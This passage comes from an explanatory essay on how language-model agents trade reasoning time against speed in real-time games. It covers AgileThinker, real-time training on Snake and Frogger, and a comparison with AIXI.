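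They compared four agents built from the Chinese company DeepSeek's models. The first uses DeepSeek-V3, which answers without long reasoning. The second uses DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length and then commits itself to several moves. The third runs both models side by side. The fourth has R1 write a short program that then chooses the moves. These are the average scores over the three games at medium difficulty, where 1 is the best result observed:

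| Tokens per game step | Fast model | Slow planner | Both together | Program written by the planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 0.39 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.58 |
| 16,000 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| 8,000 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.77 | 0.41 |
| 4,000 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.58 | 0.25 |

The slow planner was the best of the four agents at the slowest pace and the worst at the two fastest, though its reasoning did not get worse as the pace increased. In one game of Snake, it correctly worked out that the nearest food was a trap, but by then the snake had moved, and the plan drove the snake into a wall.

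Even the fastest of these games is very slow by human standards. Wen and colleagues measured about 0.047 seconds per token on DeepSeek's own service, so 4,000 tokens took about three minutes and 32,000 took 25 minutes. They also ran the games in real time, with one step every six minutes, and the slow planner scored 0.12 in the road game, 0.04 in Snake and 0 in the kitchen game. Faster hardware would shorten all these times but would not change the pattern of results in the table, which depends only on how much a model can write before the game's next step.

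Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Win Fast or Lose Slow* that the best balance between speed and quality differs from task to task, so thinking less isn't always better. By adjusting this balance, they improved the win rate in the fighting game Street Fighter by up to 80% and the daily yield in a trading task by up to 26.52%.

*StreamDecisionBench* (2026) tests models on decisions about a stream of text that keeps changing. Without a time limit, a system called Jev was 27 to 38 percentage points less accurate than three rivals, but when time counted, it beat all three by 6 to 13 points. Two of the rivals, Terra and Luna, then had to answer without reasoning. Terra became 0.77 seconds faster and was still 81.9% accurate without a time limit, and its timed score rose to 55.5%. Luna became 1.13 seconds faster, but its untimed accuracy fell by 46.4 points, so its timed score dropped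 to 30.9%.

### Fast reactions alongside slow planning

Wen and colleagues try to avoid this choice with AgileThinker, the agent that runs both models. The slow model reasons continuously. Towards the end of each game step, the fast model reads the current state of the game and whatever the slow model has written so far, finished or not, and picks a move. An old plan can still be useful because the fast model can adapt it to what has happened since.

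The combination's average score also fell less as the games became harder. With 8,000 tokens per step, it fell from 0.88 on easy games to 0.50 on hard ones, while the fast model's fell from 0.89 to 0.15. The best share of each step for the fast model was about 5,000 of the 8,000 tokens in the road game and about 2,000 in the other two, and finding these values takes trial and error.

Wen and colleagues write that AgileThinker consistently outperforms agents of a single type, which is a little too strong. With plenty of time, the slow planner did better in Snake, scoring 0.96 to AgileThinker's 0.83. With DeepSeek's later model V3.2 and hard games, the fast mode alone beat AgileThinker in two of the three games at 4,000 tokens per step. The comparison also favours AgileThinker because it runs two models at the same time, which together can write up to twice as many tokens per step as either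 could alone. Bounded optimality would require comparing all the agents on the same machine.

Wen and colleagues tried using R1 alone and stopping its reasoning when time ran out. The average score was 0.01, and the model usually had no usable move when it was cut off. Unlike the tree search in the AIXI approximation, a chain of reasoning is not inherently interruptible. The doubling schedule can make a calculation interruptible if its length can be set in advance, but the length of a language model's reasoning is hard to set. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash accepts a limit on its reasoning but often exceeded it.

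### Computing before the moment of action

An agent can also do more of its work beforehand. In the last column of Wen and colleagues' table, R1 writes a program that then responds to each new state of the game almost at once. In the road-crossing game this worked very well given enough time, scoring 0.94 at 32,000 tokens per step, because a few lines of code can search all the ways across. In Snake it reached only 0.21, because the program looked just five moves ahead, too few to detect that the snake is about to trap itself. Writing the program also takes time, so the road-crossing score fell to 0.35 at the fastest pace.

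Training does far more of the work in advance. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with four billion parameters on Snake and Frogger (another game about crossing a road), which kept running while the model reasoned. They also inserted new observations into the model's reasoning as soon as the game produced them, so that it could revise its decision. The game started slowly, allowing 1,600 tokens per step, and sped up during training.

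They compared the result with two copies of the same model. One had trained in games that waited for it. The other had learned to answer within a fixed number of tokens. The test was a Frogger task that none of them had trained on, in which the frog has to cross the road and come back:

| Tokens per game step | Won after training in waiting games | Won after training with a fixed limit | Won after training in running games |
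|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 49.2% | 97.2% | 94.6% |
| 200 | 8.0% | 27.8% | 91.8% |
| 100 | 0.3% | 27.3% | 88.3% |
| 50 | 0.0% | 24.2% | 69.3% |

The model from the waiting games never made a move that was wrong for the state it saw, but cars hit it while it was still thinking, which happened in every game at 50 tokens per step. The model with the fixed limit always moved in time, but 75.8% of its games at that pace ended with a wrong move. The model from the running games lost 19.0% of its games by waiting too long and 11.7% through a wrong move.

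Each change helped. In Snake, on the kinds of task used in training and at 50 tokens per step, the model trained in games that wait earned 0.02 of the possible reward. Training in a running game raised this to 0.55, adding observations during the reasoning raised it to 0.60, and starting slowly raised it to 0.85.

Schneider and colleagues report an average advantage of 33% of the reward on familiar tasks, but this compares their model only with models that had no real-time training. By their own definition, the model with the fixed limit had some real-time training, and its performance was the closest to theirs. They also point out that nobody can slow down the physical world for the early stages of training, and that results from one small model in two simple games may not carry over to other tasks.

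The figures in the table exclude training time, which is reasonable if the agent will use what it has learned many times. But training helps only if the agent later faces similar situations. A model can learn in advance how traffic moves, for example, but it can't factor an RSA key before seeing it.

### Do current models follow AIXI's recipe?

Genewein and colleagues suggest in *From AGI to ASI* that large predictors combined with planning at run time approximate AIXI. On this reading, a network trained to predict enormous amounts of data replaces the universal prior, and search or long reasoning before an answer replaces expectimax. The program by Veness and colleagues had the same two parts on a much smaller scale.

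The comparison between language models and AIXI is most convincing for prediction. Training rewards a language model for giving a high probability to whatever comes next, and Solomonoff's predictor is the theoretical ideal for that task. AIXI needs an oracle to run every program that fits the history, but a trained network produces the next prediction in a single pass with a fixed amount of computation, because the slow part was done during training. However, Solomonoff's bound on errors doesn't apply to the network.

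The comparison is looser for planning. A reasoning model generates text that may cover a few possible futures instead of all of them, and its training rewards text that leads to good results, whether or not that text resembles expectimax.

Even if the reading is right, we can infer little from it about how fast such a system should be. In AIXI's formula, a bigger class of environments makes the predictor more general, and planning all the way to the horizon carries no penalty. A designer following the formula would therefore choose the largest possible predictor and the longest possible plan. In the experiments by Wen and colleagues, the slow planner was closer to this design than the fast model. It earned more than twice as much as the fast model at the slowest pace, but about a seventh as much at the fastest.

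The results of these experiments depended on choices that the recipe leaves out: how large a network to use, how many copies to run, when to read a new observation and when to stop reasoning. For the models that did well under time pressure, these choices came from trial and error or from training against a clock. Schneider and colleagues' model learned when to stop reasoning and move, a decision that AIXI never has to make.
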